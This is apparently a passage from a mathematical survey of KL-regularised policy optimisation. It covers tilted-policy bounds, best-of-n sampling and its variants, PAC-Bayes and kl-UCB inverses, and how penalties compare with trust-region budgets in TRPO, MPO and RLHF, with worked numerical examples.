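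A more familiar bound is β ln(1/p*). It holds because always taking the best actions would score r_max − β ln(1/p*) on the penalised objective, and the tilted policy scores at least as much. In the example this bound is 0.99, about twice the Lambert W bound. With a uniform reference over a million actions and one best action, it is 13.8β, and the Lambert W bound is 10.5β. Both grow roughly logarithmically with the number of actions, so a moderate reduction in temperature is enough to offset a very large increase in that number.

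The bound can also be used to set a temperature before the individual rewards are known. When p* = 0.05, setting β = 0.1/1.52 ≈ 0.066 guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1. This choice is cautious in the four-arm example, where the shortfall is only 0.026. It also doesn't account for the divergence, which someone with a fixed budget would need to check separately.

Lu and colleagues use the lemma to justify lowering the temperature in stages. Their algorithm halves the temperature at each stage, which also halves the limit on the shortfall, and does not require the reward gap between the best action and the others as an input. They tested it on ten-armed bandits with known rewards, against training at a fixed temperature of 0.1, for which the lemma allows a shortfall of up to 0.11. The fixed temperature prevented convergence to the best action, but the staged method reached it. The staged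 method also outperformed training without regularisation when the initial policy strongly favoured the worst arm, but had no clear advantage when the initial policy was uniform. Their convergence rate depends on an unproved assumption about how quickly learning slows as the temperature falls.

### Inverting the binary KL divergence

In the two-valued problem, p is known and q is unknown. Statisticians more often have the reverse problem, in which they observe a rate q and want the highest true rate p that is compatible with it:

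kl⁻¹(q, c) = the largest p with kl(q‖p) ≤ c

Here c measures how much statistical uncertainty remains. This inverse appears in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error on new data of a predictor chosen at random from a learned distribution. Reeb, Doerr and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds*, set q to the error rate on N training examples and

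c = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ))/N

where P is a distribution over predictors fixed before seeing the data and Q is the learned distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is at most kl⁻¹(q, c). *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* credits Langford and Seeger, and Maurer, with bringing the inverse into this field.

The bandit algorithm kl-UCB uses the same inverse. In round t, it chooses the arm with the highest kl⁻¹(q, c), where q is the arm's average reward so far and c is roughly ln t divided by the number of times the arm has been tried. Of two arms with the same average reward, the one tried less often therefore ranks higher. Cappé and colleagues prove that this works for any rewards in [0, 1], using the same comparison with coin flips.

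kl-UCB has a better guarantee than standard UCB, which uses a square-root bound. The main term in its limit on how often the learner takes an inferior arm is ln T/kl(μ‖μ*), compared with ln T/(2(μ* − μ)²) for UCB, where T is the number of rounds, μ is the arm's mean and μ* is the best mean. If two headlines attract clicks from 1% and 5% of visitors, the kl-UCB term is about an eighth of the UCB term.

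A formula for one order of the arguments in the KL divergence cannot simply replace a formula for the other, because the two orders give different limits. With a known rate of 0.01 and a budget of 1 nat, the new rate can reach at most 0.357 if it is the first argument and 0.654 if it is the second.

kl⁻¹ has no simple exact formula either, except in special cases such as kl⁻¹(0, c) = 1 − e^{−c}. Reeb and colleagues use bisection. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (2011) recommends Newton's method, because kl(q‖p) is strictly convex and increasing in p above q. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, take five Newton steps from the square-root bound q + √(c/2), or return 1 if that bound is at least 1. Because of convexity, starting above the solution keeps every later estimate at or above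 it, so the result is a valid upper bound on the error rate even if the calculation stops early.

The same inequality that gave the upper bound on q also gives an upper bound here. Any p with kl(q‖p) ≤ c satisfies q ln(q/p) − q + p ≤ c. For positive q, dividing by q gives

p/q − ln(p/q) ≤ 1 + c/q

This is the equation for the exponential reward, with p/q in place of the mean and c/q in place of the budget. Hence

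p ≤ −q W₋₁(−e^{−1−c/q})

For q = c = 0.01, the Lambert W bound limits p to 0.0315. The exact value is 0.0311, and the earlier limits were 0.08 and 0.04. The Lambert W bound is never above 2(q + c), which gave the 0.04 limit, because it is at most q + √(2qc) + c.

### When a closed form is worth having

Software approximates the Lambert W function numerically, often with Newton-like iterations, so using a Lambert W formula is not necessarily faster than solving the original equation. For a bandit with a few known rewards, bisection finds the exact optimum with very little computation. The bounds are more useful when the developer knows only a summary, such as a model's success rate, and they make it easy to see how the answer depends on that rate. Lambert W can also give an explicit formula for an update, as it does in a version of policy mirror descent (a method that improves a policy through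 repeated regularised steps) for language models.

Optimisation with gradients does not require a closed form. Differentiating the equation kl(q‖p) = c with respect to c gives

dp/dc = 1/((1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p)

and a similar calculation gives the derivative with respect to q. Reeb and colleagues used these derivatives to train directly on the PAC-Bayes bound, and obtained better results than with the square-root bound. Dziugaite and Roy chose the square-root form for training because the exact inverse becomes almost flat near 1, leaving little gradient to follow. Both choices can make sense. The square root can guide training while the bound is still poor, and the exact inverse gives a tighter guarantee once the bound is well below 1.

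Speed matters more when an algorithm repeats the calculation many times. Kl-UCB solves an equation for every arm in every round, and *UCBoost* (2018) presents a method meant to reduce this computation. A version of kl-UCB that uses all the observed rewards instead of their average is even slower. Cappé and colleagues consider it practical only up to about ten thousand rounds, because the number of distinct rewards in each calculation keeps growing.

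Garivier and colleagues use this more elaborate calculation only for the first (T/K)^{1/5} pulls of each arm, rounded down, where K is the number of arms, and then switch to a square-root formula. With 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, the switch comes after six pulls. They introduced the switch to get the best known kinds of guarantee both for individual problems and for the worst case, but it also removes most of the equation solving.

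## Approximating the optimal policy by sampling

When the actions are whole texts, the tilted policy is too large to tabulate, and even drawing a single response from it is hard. Sampling from it token by token requires its probability for the next token t after the text s written so far:

π_η(t|s) = π_ref(t|s) · E_ref[exp(ηr) | s, t] / E_ref[exp(ηr) | s]

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that the calculation is infeasible because each average covers every way the reference policy could finish the response.

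It is much easier to draw complete responses from the reference policy and score them than to sample from the optimal policy directly. Several methods choose one of these responses based on their rewards. These methods leave the reference model unchanged, though a developer can also train a model to imitate the chosen responses.

### The distribution of best-of-n

Best-of-n keeps the response with the highest reward out of n independent draws. Suppose no two actions have the same reward. Let F(a) be the probability that one draw from the reference has a reward no higher than r(a), and F⁻(a) the probability that its reward is strictly lower. The highest of n rewards is at most r(a) only if all n rewards are, which has probability F(a)^n. Subtracting the probability that all n are strictly lower gives

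π_BoN(a) = F(a)^n − F⁻(a)^n

In the four-arm example, F is 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1. Best-of-3 picks arm 1 with probability 0.5³ = 0.125 and arm 2 with probability 0.8³ − 0.5³ = 0.387. The same subtraction gives 0.345 for arm 3 and 0.143 for arm 4. Best-of-3 has an expected reward of 0.612 and a divergence of 0.363 nats.

### The divergence formula and its limits

Many papers have reported the divergence of best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n. To see where this comes from, replace each reward with its rank u, the fraction of reference responses that score no higher. If rewards are continuous, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference. The highest of n ranks is below u with probability u^n, so its density is n u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

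KL(π_BoN‖π_ref) = ln n + (n − 1) E_BoN[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n under best-of-n.

With discrete actions, each action occupies an interval of ranks as wide as its reference probability. Best-of-n is then equivalent to drawing n uniform ranks and reporting only which interval contains the highest. Discarding the rank's position within the interval cannot increase the divergence, so the formula becomes an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved this bound in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* for finitely many responses with distinct rewards. Mroueh used the argument about discarding information, with exponential variables in place of ranks, to cover tied rewards and infinite sets of responses.

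The gap can be large. If the reference produces a good and a bad response with equal probability, best-of-n returns the bad one with probability 2^(−n). The true divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit and gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no response has a reference probability above δ. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied texts and modest n, but it can be loose for prompts with an obvious answer. They found it loose even at n ≈ 20 for "What is the capital of France?", using the Gemma 9B model with the response's log-likelihood as the reward.

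They propose an estimator that uses q, the reference probability of the selected response:

d_n(q) = (1 − q)^n ( ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − q) − (n − 1)/n ) + (1 − (1 − q)^n) ln( (1 − (1 − q)^n)/q )

This expression is the exact divergence when the best response has probability q and each other response has negligible probability. The first term covers the case where no draw finds the best response, and the second covers the case where at least one does. When q is the true probability of the best response, d_n(q) is a proven upper bound on the divergence. A developer rarely knows which response is best, so the estimator uses the probability of the selected response instead and averages the result over repeated runs. This average never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that it is never below the true divergence, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the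 conjecture.

| n | Expected reward | Actual KL | Estimator, on average | Formula | Best reward at the actual KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.503 | 0.141 | 0.189 | 0.193 | 0.507 |
| 3 | 0.612 | 0.363 | 0.418 | 0.432 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.683 | 0.566 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.689 |
| 8 | 0.815 | 1.116 | 1.150 | 1.204 | 0.819 |
| 16 | 0.904 | 1.702 | 1.729 | 1.835 | 0.906 |
| 32 | 0.961 | 2.286 | 2.310 | 2.497 | 0.961 |

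In the four-arm example, the estimator barely improves on the formula at n = 3 but removes most of the error at n = 32. At n = 64, the formula gives 3.17 nats, more than the 3.0 nats of a policy that always takes arm 4. Because the formula overstates the KL, published reward-KL curves that rely on it make best-of-n look worse than it is.

The number of draws must be a whole number, which also limits how closely best-of-n can match the budget. With a budget of 0.5 nats, best-of-3 leaves 0.14 nats unused and best-of-4 exceeds the budget. Using best-of-4 two thirds of the time and best-of-3 otherwise stays within the budget because KL divergence is convex. This mixture gives an expected reward of 0.659, compared with the optimum of 0.668.

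### How close best-of-n comes to the tilted policy

Best-of-3 earns an expected reward only 0.006 below the maximum possible at its divergence. The tilted policy with the same divergence is (0.153, 0.321, 0.339, 0.186), so best-of-3 takes arm 2 too often and arm 4 too rarely. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so raising arm 4's reward from 1 to 100 would not change its choices, but it would move the tilted policy sharply towards arm 4.

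This matters when one rare action is far better than the rest. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with reference probabilities (0.75, 0.20, 0.05) and rewards (0.016, 0.164, 0.820). Best-of-5 has an expected reward of 0.277 at a divergence of 0.60 nats, while the tilted policy has 0.373 at the same divergence. Best-of-n stays well below the frontier in this example until n is about 50.

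The best-of-n policy and the tilted policy are the same for one shape of reward distribution. With continuous rewards, the best-of-n density n u^(n−1) is an exponential tilt of the reference by (n − 1) ln u, so it equals the tilted policy only if ηr differs from (n − 1) ln u by a constant. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves this condition in terms of rewards, showing that there must be a highest reward b and that the probability of a reward no higher than l must be exp(η(l − b)/(n − 1)). No discrete distribution satisfies this, but a fine-grained one can come close. For a vocabulary of d equally likely tokens with logarithmic rewards of this kind, the divergence between the two policies is about n/(8(n − 2)d²), or 0.000016 nats for n = 10 and d = 100.

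The exact shape of the reward distribution matters less for long texts. Suppose a text has m tokens, its reward is a sum over tokens, and the budget is δ nats per token. Yang and colleagues proved that, when tokens are drawn independently, best-of-n with n = exp(mδ) achieves asymptotically the same reward as the optimal policy. The probability that a reference text averages at least s reward per token falls roughly as exp(−mJ(s)), so the best of exp(mδ) draws reaches the level where J(s) = δ. Since J(s) is also the least divergence per token needed to achieve an average of s, no policy within the budget can do appreciably better. In an example with three possible tokens and ten-token texts, the average mix of tokens from best-of-3 was already very close to the optimum.

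The 2026 extension covers texts generated by a Markov chain, with a reward that is summed over transitions. The chain must be aperiodic and able to reach every state from every other. The divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy, divided by m, then tends to zero as m grows. This doesn't imply that the two policies converge, because the total divergence could still grow like √m. Rewards for a whole response, such as whether its final answer is correct, generally aren't sums over transitions either.

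Mroueh gives a bound for finite n. If rewards lie between −M and M, n = e^ε, and β is the temperature that uses the whole budget, then

KL(π_BoN‖π_{1/β}) ≤ √(2π) M (e^(2M/β) − 1) e^(−ε/2) / β

The last exponential shrinks as the budget grows, but β also falls, which increases the other factors. For best-of-3 in the four-arm example, with rewards shifted to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the bound exceeds 800 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.36 nats. For a fixed reward, the divergence does not always vanish as the budget grows. With uniform rewards, it tends to e − 2 ≈ 0.72 nats, because best-of-n with n = e^ε uses about one nat less than the budget. Over a long text, that one nat is negligible per token.

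### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n adds a temperature to the selection. It draws n responses from the reference policy and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(ηr), where r is the response's reward. Very small η gives the reference policy and very large η gives ordinary best-of-n. For any fixed η, the result approaches the tilted policy as n grows, because the average of exp(ηr) over the sample approaches its expectation under the reference policy.

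*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

KL(π_η‖π_soft) ≤ ln(1 + V/n), where V = exp(A(2η) − 2A(η)) − 1

V is the relative variance of exp(ηr), which also determines the error of a sampled partition function. In the four-arm example with a budget of half a nat, V ≈ 1.23, so 123 draws guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01 nats from the optimal policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward falls short of the optimal policy's by a fraction of at most M/(M + n), where M + 1 is the largest value the ratio π_η(a)/π_ref(a) can take.

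The paper also states that the 1/n rate for the divergence cannot be improved, which is wrong. The average error in each selection probability shrinks as 1/n, and the divergence is roughly quadratic in these errors, so it shrinks as 1/n². For two equally likely actions, with η chosen so that the tilted policy takes the better one 75% of the time, the divergence is 0.035 nats at n = 2, 0.0077 at n = 4 and 0.0017 at n = 8. It falls by a factor of more than four each time n doubles. The bound at n = 8 is 0.031 nats.

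Under a fixed budget, the divergence from the reference matters more. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, bound it above by ln(n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−η))) for rewards between 0 and 1. This bound is zero at η = 0 and rises to ln n, slightly above the usual formula, as η grows. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* gives a more useful guarantee, that soft best-of-n is never further from the reference than the tilted policy with the same η. A value of η that keeps the tilted policy within budget therefore does the same for soft best-of-n, whatever the value of n. A developer can also check the budget from samples, because the average divergence of the selection weights from equal weights is an upper bound on the divergence of soft best-of-n from the reference.

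### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and η. Khalaf and colleagues, whose main concern is selection by a flawed proxy reward, propose a method with only one. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many draws. Averaging u^n over this random n gives a highest rank below u with probability u e^(μ(u−1)), and differentiating gives the density

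(1 + μu) e^(μ(u−1))

If the reward is the rank itself, the tilted density is proportional to e^(ηu). Best-of-Poisson has the same exponential form apart from a linear factor, and a slightly different rate largely compensates for it. Khalaf and colleagues find numerically that best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the reference is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted policy with the same expected reward. At an average rank of 0.8, the divergence is 0.636 nats for best-of-4, 0.618 for best-of-Poisson and 0.617 for the tilted policy. Best-of-Poisson needs 4.7 draws on average to reach that rank.

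*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that this closeness depends on uniformly distributed rewards. A developer can make rewards roughly uniform by replacing each score with its rank among reference responses, but the method is then nearly optimal for the rank, not for the original score. The loss in the original score may be small, as in the four-arm example, where μ = 3.3 uses half a nat and gives a reward of 0.667, just below the optimum. The loss is larger in the example with one rare and much better action, where μ = 4 gives 0.27 at 0.52 nats, while the optimum there is 0.35.

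### Rejection sampling against a reward cap

Rejection sampling can draw from the tilted policy exactly. Choose a cap c that no reward exceeds, draw an action from the reference, and accept it with probability exp(η(r(a) − c)). If it is rejected, draw again. Accepted actions appear in proportion to π_ref(a) exp(ηr(a)), as required, and nobody has to compute the normalising sum. The average number of draws is

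exp(ηc − A(η))

In the four-arm example with a budget of half a nat, a cap of 1 requires 4.5 draws on average. An unnecessarily high cap of 1.2 still gives the right policy but requires 8.2 draws on average. If the cap is too low, the method treats every reward above the cap as equal to it.

Rejection sampling has no fixed limit on the number of draws, which is inconvenient. *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) fixes the number at n, adds independent exponential noise with mean 1 to each response's ηr, and keeps the response with the highest total. The probability that a response's total reaches η times the highest possible reward equals its acceptance probability in rejection sampling. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so the amount by which a response passes that threshold does not depend on its reward. The output is therefore an exact draw from the tilted policy unless all n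 responses fall short.

If each draw is accepted with probability α, the chance that all n are rejected is (1 − α)^n. In the four-arm example α is 0.22, so ten draws give an exact sample 92% of the time and 19 draws 99% of the time. Soft best-of-n is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise instead, which doesn't have this property. In the example with one rare, much better action, at β = 0.5 and n = 10, Liu and colleagues calculate that the tilted policy's divergence from soft best-of-n is 0.0062 nats and its divergence from ExpBoN is 0.0004 nats. They also prove that, for every n, ExpBoN's expected reward is at least that of soft best-of-n and at most that of the tilted policy.

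*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a similar result for any target policy that gives each action at most M times its probability under the reference. With n draws, the total variation error of approximate rejection sampling is exponentially small in n/M.

### How many draws a budget requires

Any method that selects from reference draws can return an action only if that action is among the draws. The expected number of times action a appears is the expected number of draws multiplied by π_ref(a), so the new policy's probability π(a) cannot exceed this product. The logarithm of π(a)/π_ref(a) is then at most the logarithm of the expected number of draws, and so is the KL divergence. Reaching a divergence of ε therefore takes at least e^ε draws on average.

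One simple method meets this limit exactly by drawing responses until one reaches a reward threshold, then returning it. Beirami and colleagues show that if a response from the reference meets the threshold with probability w, the method needs 1/w draws on average and has a divergence of ln(1/w). It treats all responses above the threshold alike, so it gains less reward than the optimal policy for the same divergence.

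The table compares the methods for rewards that are uniform between 0 and 1, treating n as continuous for best-of-n.

| Method | Draws at 1 nat | At 2 nats | At 4 nats | At 8 nats | Reward at 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward threshold | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | 2,981 | 0.816 |
| Best-of-n | 6.3 | 19.1 | 147 | 8,102 | 0.863 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 7.2 | 20.0 | 148 | 8,103 | 0.865 |
| Rejection sampling from the tilted policy | 7.4 | 20.1 | 148 | 8,103 | 0.865 |

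At large budgets, every method except the threshold method needs about e^(ε+1) draws, and each extra nat of budget multiplies that number by e. If computation matters more than divergence, the threshold method is the better choice. With an average of 7.4 draws, it gives a reward of 0.93, compared with 0.875 for best-of-7.

These numbers depend on the reward distribution. If there are finitely many actions and the cap equals the highest reward, rejection sampling needs at most 1/p* draws on average, or 20 in the four-arm example. Normally distributed rewards have no finite cap, and for them V in the soft best-of-n bound grows as e^(2ε). At ε = 8 nats, we need about 84 million draws for that bound to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 from the tilted policy, though far fewer may suffice in practice.

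The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence, so selecting among complete responses is impractical for large changes to long texts. Suppose a text consists of 100 tokens, each good or bad with equal probability, and the goal is to make 75% of them good on average. This requires a KL divergence of at least 13.1 nats, and hence at least 480,000 complete texts per response. Drawing each token twice and keeping the better one does the same with 200 token draws. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* compares the two approaches in general and notes that selecting token by token requires a reward for every token, which can take substantial resources to obtain.

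Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise best-of-n, a compromise that selects among blocks of text, generally reaches similar trade-offs with a tenth as many draws. Liu and colleagues applied ExpBoN to single steps of mathematical reasoning, where a small model proposes candidate steps and a larger one helps to score them. Because ExpBoN can work as rejection sampling, the system can stop scoring once it accepts a step. For one family of models, this reduced estimated computation by 14% with two candidates and 39% with 16, compared with a version based on soft best-of-n. For another family, the reduction was 45% with 16 candidates. Average accuracy on three benchmarks changed by at most 0.8 percentage points in the four settings they tabulated. The likelihood ratio between the two models has no natural upper limit, so they had to clip it, which introduces an error that more draws cannot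 remove.

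## Penalty or constraint over repeated updates

For a single problem with known rewards, a KL penalty and a KL budget lead to the same policies. Many reinforcement learning algorithms update a policy hundreds of times, estimate the rewards from new, noisy data each time, and use the latest policy as the next reference. A fixed budget then corresponds to a penalty weight β that changes with every estimate. If the estimated differences between arms are small, β is small too, and the policy moves as far as it would for large differences.

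### A two-armed bandit with noisy rewards

Lazić, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration*, show the consequences in a two-armed bandit. The better arm has a mean reward of Δ/2 and the worse arm −Δ/2, so the gap is Δ. Each observed reward includes normal noise with variance σ². In phase k, the learner draws τ actions from the current policy π_k and averages the rewards of each arm, counting an untried arm as zero. It estimates the gap, Δ̂_k, as the difference between the two averages, then updates the policy.

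The penalised update, known as mirror descent, maximises Δ̂_k π(better) − β KL(π‖π_k). This adds ηΔ̂_k to the log-odds of the better arm. Starting from equal probabilities, the log-odds after k phases are

ln( π(better)/π(worse) ) = η (Δ̂_1 + … + Δ̂_k)

The true gaps add up to kΔ, while the sum of independent errors of similar size grows in proportion to √k, so the errors matter less as k increases.

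The constrained update is a simple case of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO):

maximise Δ̂_k π(better) subject to KL(π_k‖π) ≤ ε

The objective is linear in one probability, so the best policy is always at the edge of the budget, and only the sign of Δ̂_k affects which edge. The table shows both updates over five made-up estimates that average 0.5, with η = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Phase | Estimated gap | Sum of gaps | π(better), penalised | π(better), constrained |
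|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.898 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.769 | 0.9997 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.750 | 0.605 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.870 | 0.944 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 1.000 |

The constrained policy finds the better arm sooner, but one slightly negative estimate cuts its probability of choosing that arm from nearly 1 to 0.605. An estimate of −10 would have had the same effect.

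### The regret bound

Regret is the total reward lost compared with always taking the better arm. Lazić and colleagues prove that after T pulls the constrained update has an expected regret of at least

(Δ/2) · Φ(−√τ Δ/(2σ)) · (1 − e^(−ε)) · (T − τ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Every factor except the last is a positive constant, so the regret grows linearly with T.

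The middle factors come from two facts. First, whatever the policy, the estimated gap has the wrong sign in each phase with probability at least Φ(−√τ Δ/(2σ)), with equality when the pulls split evenly between the arms or all go to one of them. Second, after a wrong sign, the better arm's probability is at most e^(−ε), because even a policy that was certain of that arm moves until −ln π(better) = ε. Each pull of the worse arm loses Δ in expected reward, but the proof counts only Δ/2, so the bound could be doubled.

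An earlier analysis shows that the penalised update has regret of at most order T^(3/4), or √T if every estimate uses all the data so far.

The simulations used gaps of 0.5 and 1, a noise variance of 1, values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for both ε and η, and 100 phases of 20 pulls. The penalised update converged to the better arm in every setting. The constrained update found it quickly but kept switching away, even with the larger gap. The formula gives a wrong sign in at least 13% of phases for a gap of 0.5 and 1.3% for a gap of 1. With the smaller gap and ε = 0.5, the guaranteed regret over the 2,000 pulls is only 26, compared with 500 for choosing at random. Linear growth is therefore a serious problem in long runs but may not be in short ones.

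### What the result depends on

The bound requires a fixed budget. If ε shrank in proportion to 1/k, the same argument would guarantee a loss that grows only with the logarithm of the number of phases. Larger batches also help. With a gap of 0.5, increasing τ from 20 to 200 lowers the minimum chance of a wrong sign from 13% to about 0.02%. Lazić and colleagues suggest that TRPO's practical success is partly due to good estimates, and perhaps to researchers keeping the best policy from a whole run.

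Keeping old data would make wrong signs rarer but would not by itself remove the linear term. With ε = 0.5, two wrong signs at the start cut the better arm's probability from 0.5 to 0.0003. The learner then almost never tries that arm, so an unlucky early average may never improve.

The direction of the KL divergence also determines whether the policy can return to an arm it has dropped. It can in TRPO, which puts the old policy first, but not in MPO, which puts the new policy first. With the new policy first and ε = 0.5, the policy would settle permanently on one arm if the first two estimates had the same sign. With a gap of 0.5 and 20 pulls per phase, both estimates would have the wrong sign in about 3% of runs. Regret would still be linear, but it would come from these few runs staying on the worse arm rather than from repeated lapses in every run.

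The penalised update also needs estimation errors to cancel. Counting an untried arm as zero is harmless here only because the mean rewards lie on either side of zero. If both means were positive, the estimate for an untried arm would be too low in every phase, and these errors would add up when the estimates were summed. In long decision problems, errors are often largest early in training, and a constant β gives those early estimates the same weight as later ones. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) therefore proposes a larger β when errors are large, which gives those estimates less influence.

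### Evidence from larger problems

Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, prove that KL regularisation also averages value estimates in long decision problems, so that errors average out instead of accumulating. But an exact update would have to store every past estimate, and each may be a neural network. Davey, Shilova and colleagues (2025), in *StaQ*, keep only the last M networks. In tests on five simplified Atari games, with 20 random seeds per game, performance rose almost steadily as M increased from 1, which has no KL penalty, to about 300, where it nearly matched the performance with every network kept. On one game, keeping 300 networks instead of 1 increased training time only from 9.6 to 10.5 hours.

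StaQ also generally outperformed a TRPO-style update that estimated values the same way. This supports the averaging argument, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a penalty instead of a constraint, because the TRPO version also had to represent each new policy with a single network.

Lazić and colleagues' own larger experiments have a similar difficulty. In one, the learner saw a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and earned a reward of 1 for naming it correctly and 0 otherwise, over 100 phases of 1,000 images. Two methods that trained the network to imitate the tilted policy learned much faster than two that followed the gradient of the expected reward, one with a penalty and one with a constraint. The main difference was therefore the shape of the training loss, which for the faster methods is convex in the network's final outputs. The constrained method did best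 with ε between 50 and 200, a limit so loose that it can hardly have mattered.

The other experiments used three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, and catching a ball in a cup. On the balancing task, all methods came close to the best possible score, but the constrained method oscillated more when the policy was a simple log-linear model. It tended to do better with a neural network. On the two harder tasks, the constrained method found good policies but tended to learn more slowly and to oscillate near the optimum. One of the imitation methods sometimes settled on a worse policy. These results are consistent with the theory but don't test it closely, because each method had only five runs and performance on these tasks also depends on exploration.

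### Why many algorithms use a budget

The theory behind TRPO also calls for a penalty. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) proves that, with exact value estimates, a large enough β guarantees no update makes the policy worse. A β of 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage is enough. Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and an action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 40,000, which would make each step tiny. The paper therefore uses a "trust region", a limit on the average divergence from the last policy across states, and sets it to 0.01 nats in all its experiments.

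It also compares this with a fixed penalty, using the best of several penalty strengths for each task. In simulation, both versions learned to balance a pole and to swim, but only the budgeted one learned to hop and walk forwards. This result is compatible with the two-armed bandit, which tests something different. In the bandit, the gap never changes and noise near the optimum causes the trouble. When a robot learns to walk, the scale of its advantages changes as it improves, so a fixed β can be too strict at one stage and too loose at another.

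Abdolmaleki and colleagues used a budget in MPO because the scale of rewards is arbitrary. *SPO* (2024) reports that a budget was far easier to choose than a penalty, and that the same budget worked in every environment tested. Penalties for language models also need tuning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human ratings were poor when the penalty coefficient β was 0 or 2 and best when it was around 0.01 to 0.02.

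Adjusting the penalty to meet a target divergence is not always much better than fixing it. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) say that it is hard to find one penalty coefficient β that suits different problems, or even one problem throughout training. But in their tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, fixed coefficients from 0.3 to 10 scored between 0.62 and 0.72, and adjusted ones scored between 0.68 and 0.74, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. Clipping the change in each action's probability scored up to 0.82.

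### Adjusting the penalty by feedback

Adjusted penalties are a compromise between a penalty and a constraint. The algorithm changes β to steer the measured divergence towards a target. Schulman and colleagues' version doubles β if the divergence from the last policy is more than 1.5 times the target, and halves β if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5.

Ziegler and colleagues used a gentler rule in the first work on fine-tuning language models from human preferences:

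e_t = clip( (KL(π_t‖π_ref) − ε)/ε, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

Here e_t is the relative error, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2. A single update can therefore change β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The KL targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 for positive text. The summarisation experiments used fixed β values of 0.03 and 0.1 instead.

In the four-arm example, suppose the policy is always optimal for the current β and the target is 0.5 nats. Starting from β = 1, the rule takes about 50 updates to bring the divergence within 20% of the target. After that, each update removes about 16% of the remaining error. Bisection is much faster if the divergence is known exactly, but with noisy measurements, a wrong comparison permanently discards the half of the interval that contains the answer.

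That mistake is usually small, because a comparison is only likely to be wrong when β is already close to the right value. The bigger problem is that the right β changes during training and may leave the interval, whereas feedback can follow it. The gradient steps on β in MPO and V-MPO are also a form of feedback, but they add to β and so can push it below zero, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' rule multiplies β and always keeps it positive.

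A weakness of feedback is delay. A model takes time to respond to a new β, and β keeps rising as long as the divergence is above the target. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run in which the reward began to fall partway through training. The model had moved far from the original, and the penalty had grown large enough to dominate the reward. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that later work on constrained reinforcement learning borrowed full PID controllers from engineering. These also respond to the accumulated error and to how fast the error is changing, which can reduce overshooting.

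### Budgets per step and in total

Schulman and colleagues' target applies to the divergence of each update, like the budget in TRPO, while Ziegler and colleagues' target applies to the total divergence from the original model. Limiting each update does not limit the total, which can grow much faster than the sum of the divergences of the individual updates.

Suppose the reward is normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation σ. Each update with a budget of ε shifts the mean by σ√(2ε), so N updates shift it by Nσ√(2ε). The divergence from the original policy is then N²ε, not Nε. At 0.01 nats per update, 100 updates can take the policy 100 nats from where it started. If noise made the steps point in random directions, the average divergence would be about Nε.

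The four-arm example follows the same pattern until the policy is close to always choosing the best arm. In this table, the rewards are known and KL(new policy ‖ previous policy) is 0.01 nats for each update.

| Updates | Sum of step divergences | KL from the original reference | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
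| 16 | 0.16 | 1.9 | 0.92 |

The policy exceeds the half-nat KL budget at the eighth update, and after about two dozen updates it always chooses arm 4. With a fixed penalty on KL divergence from the previous policy, drift from the reference accumulates in the same way. When rewards are known, N updates at inverse temperature η give exactly the reference policy tilted at inverse temperature Nη, so the penalty only determines how fast the policy moves away from the reference.

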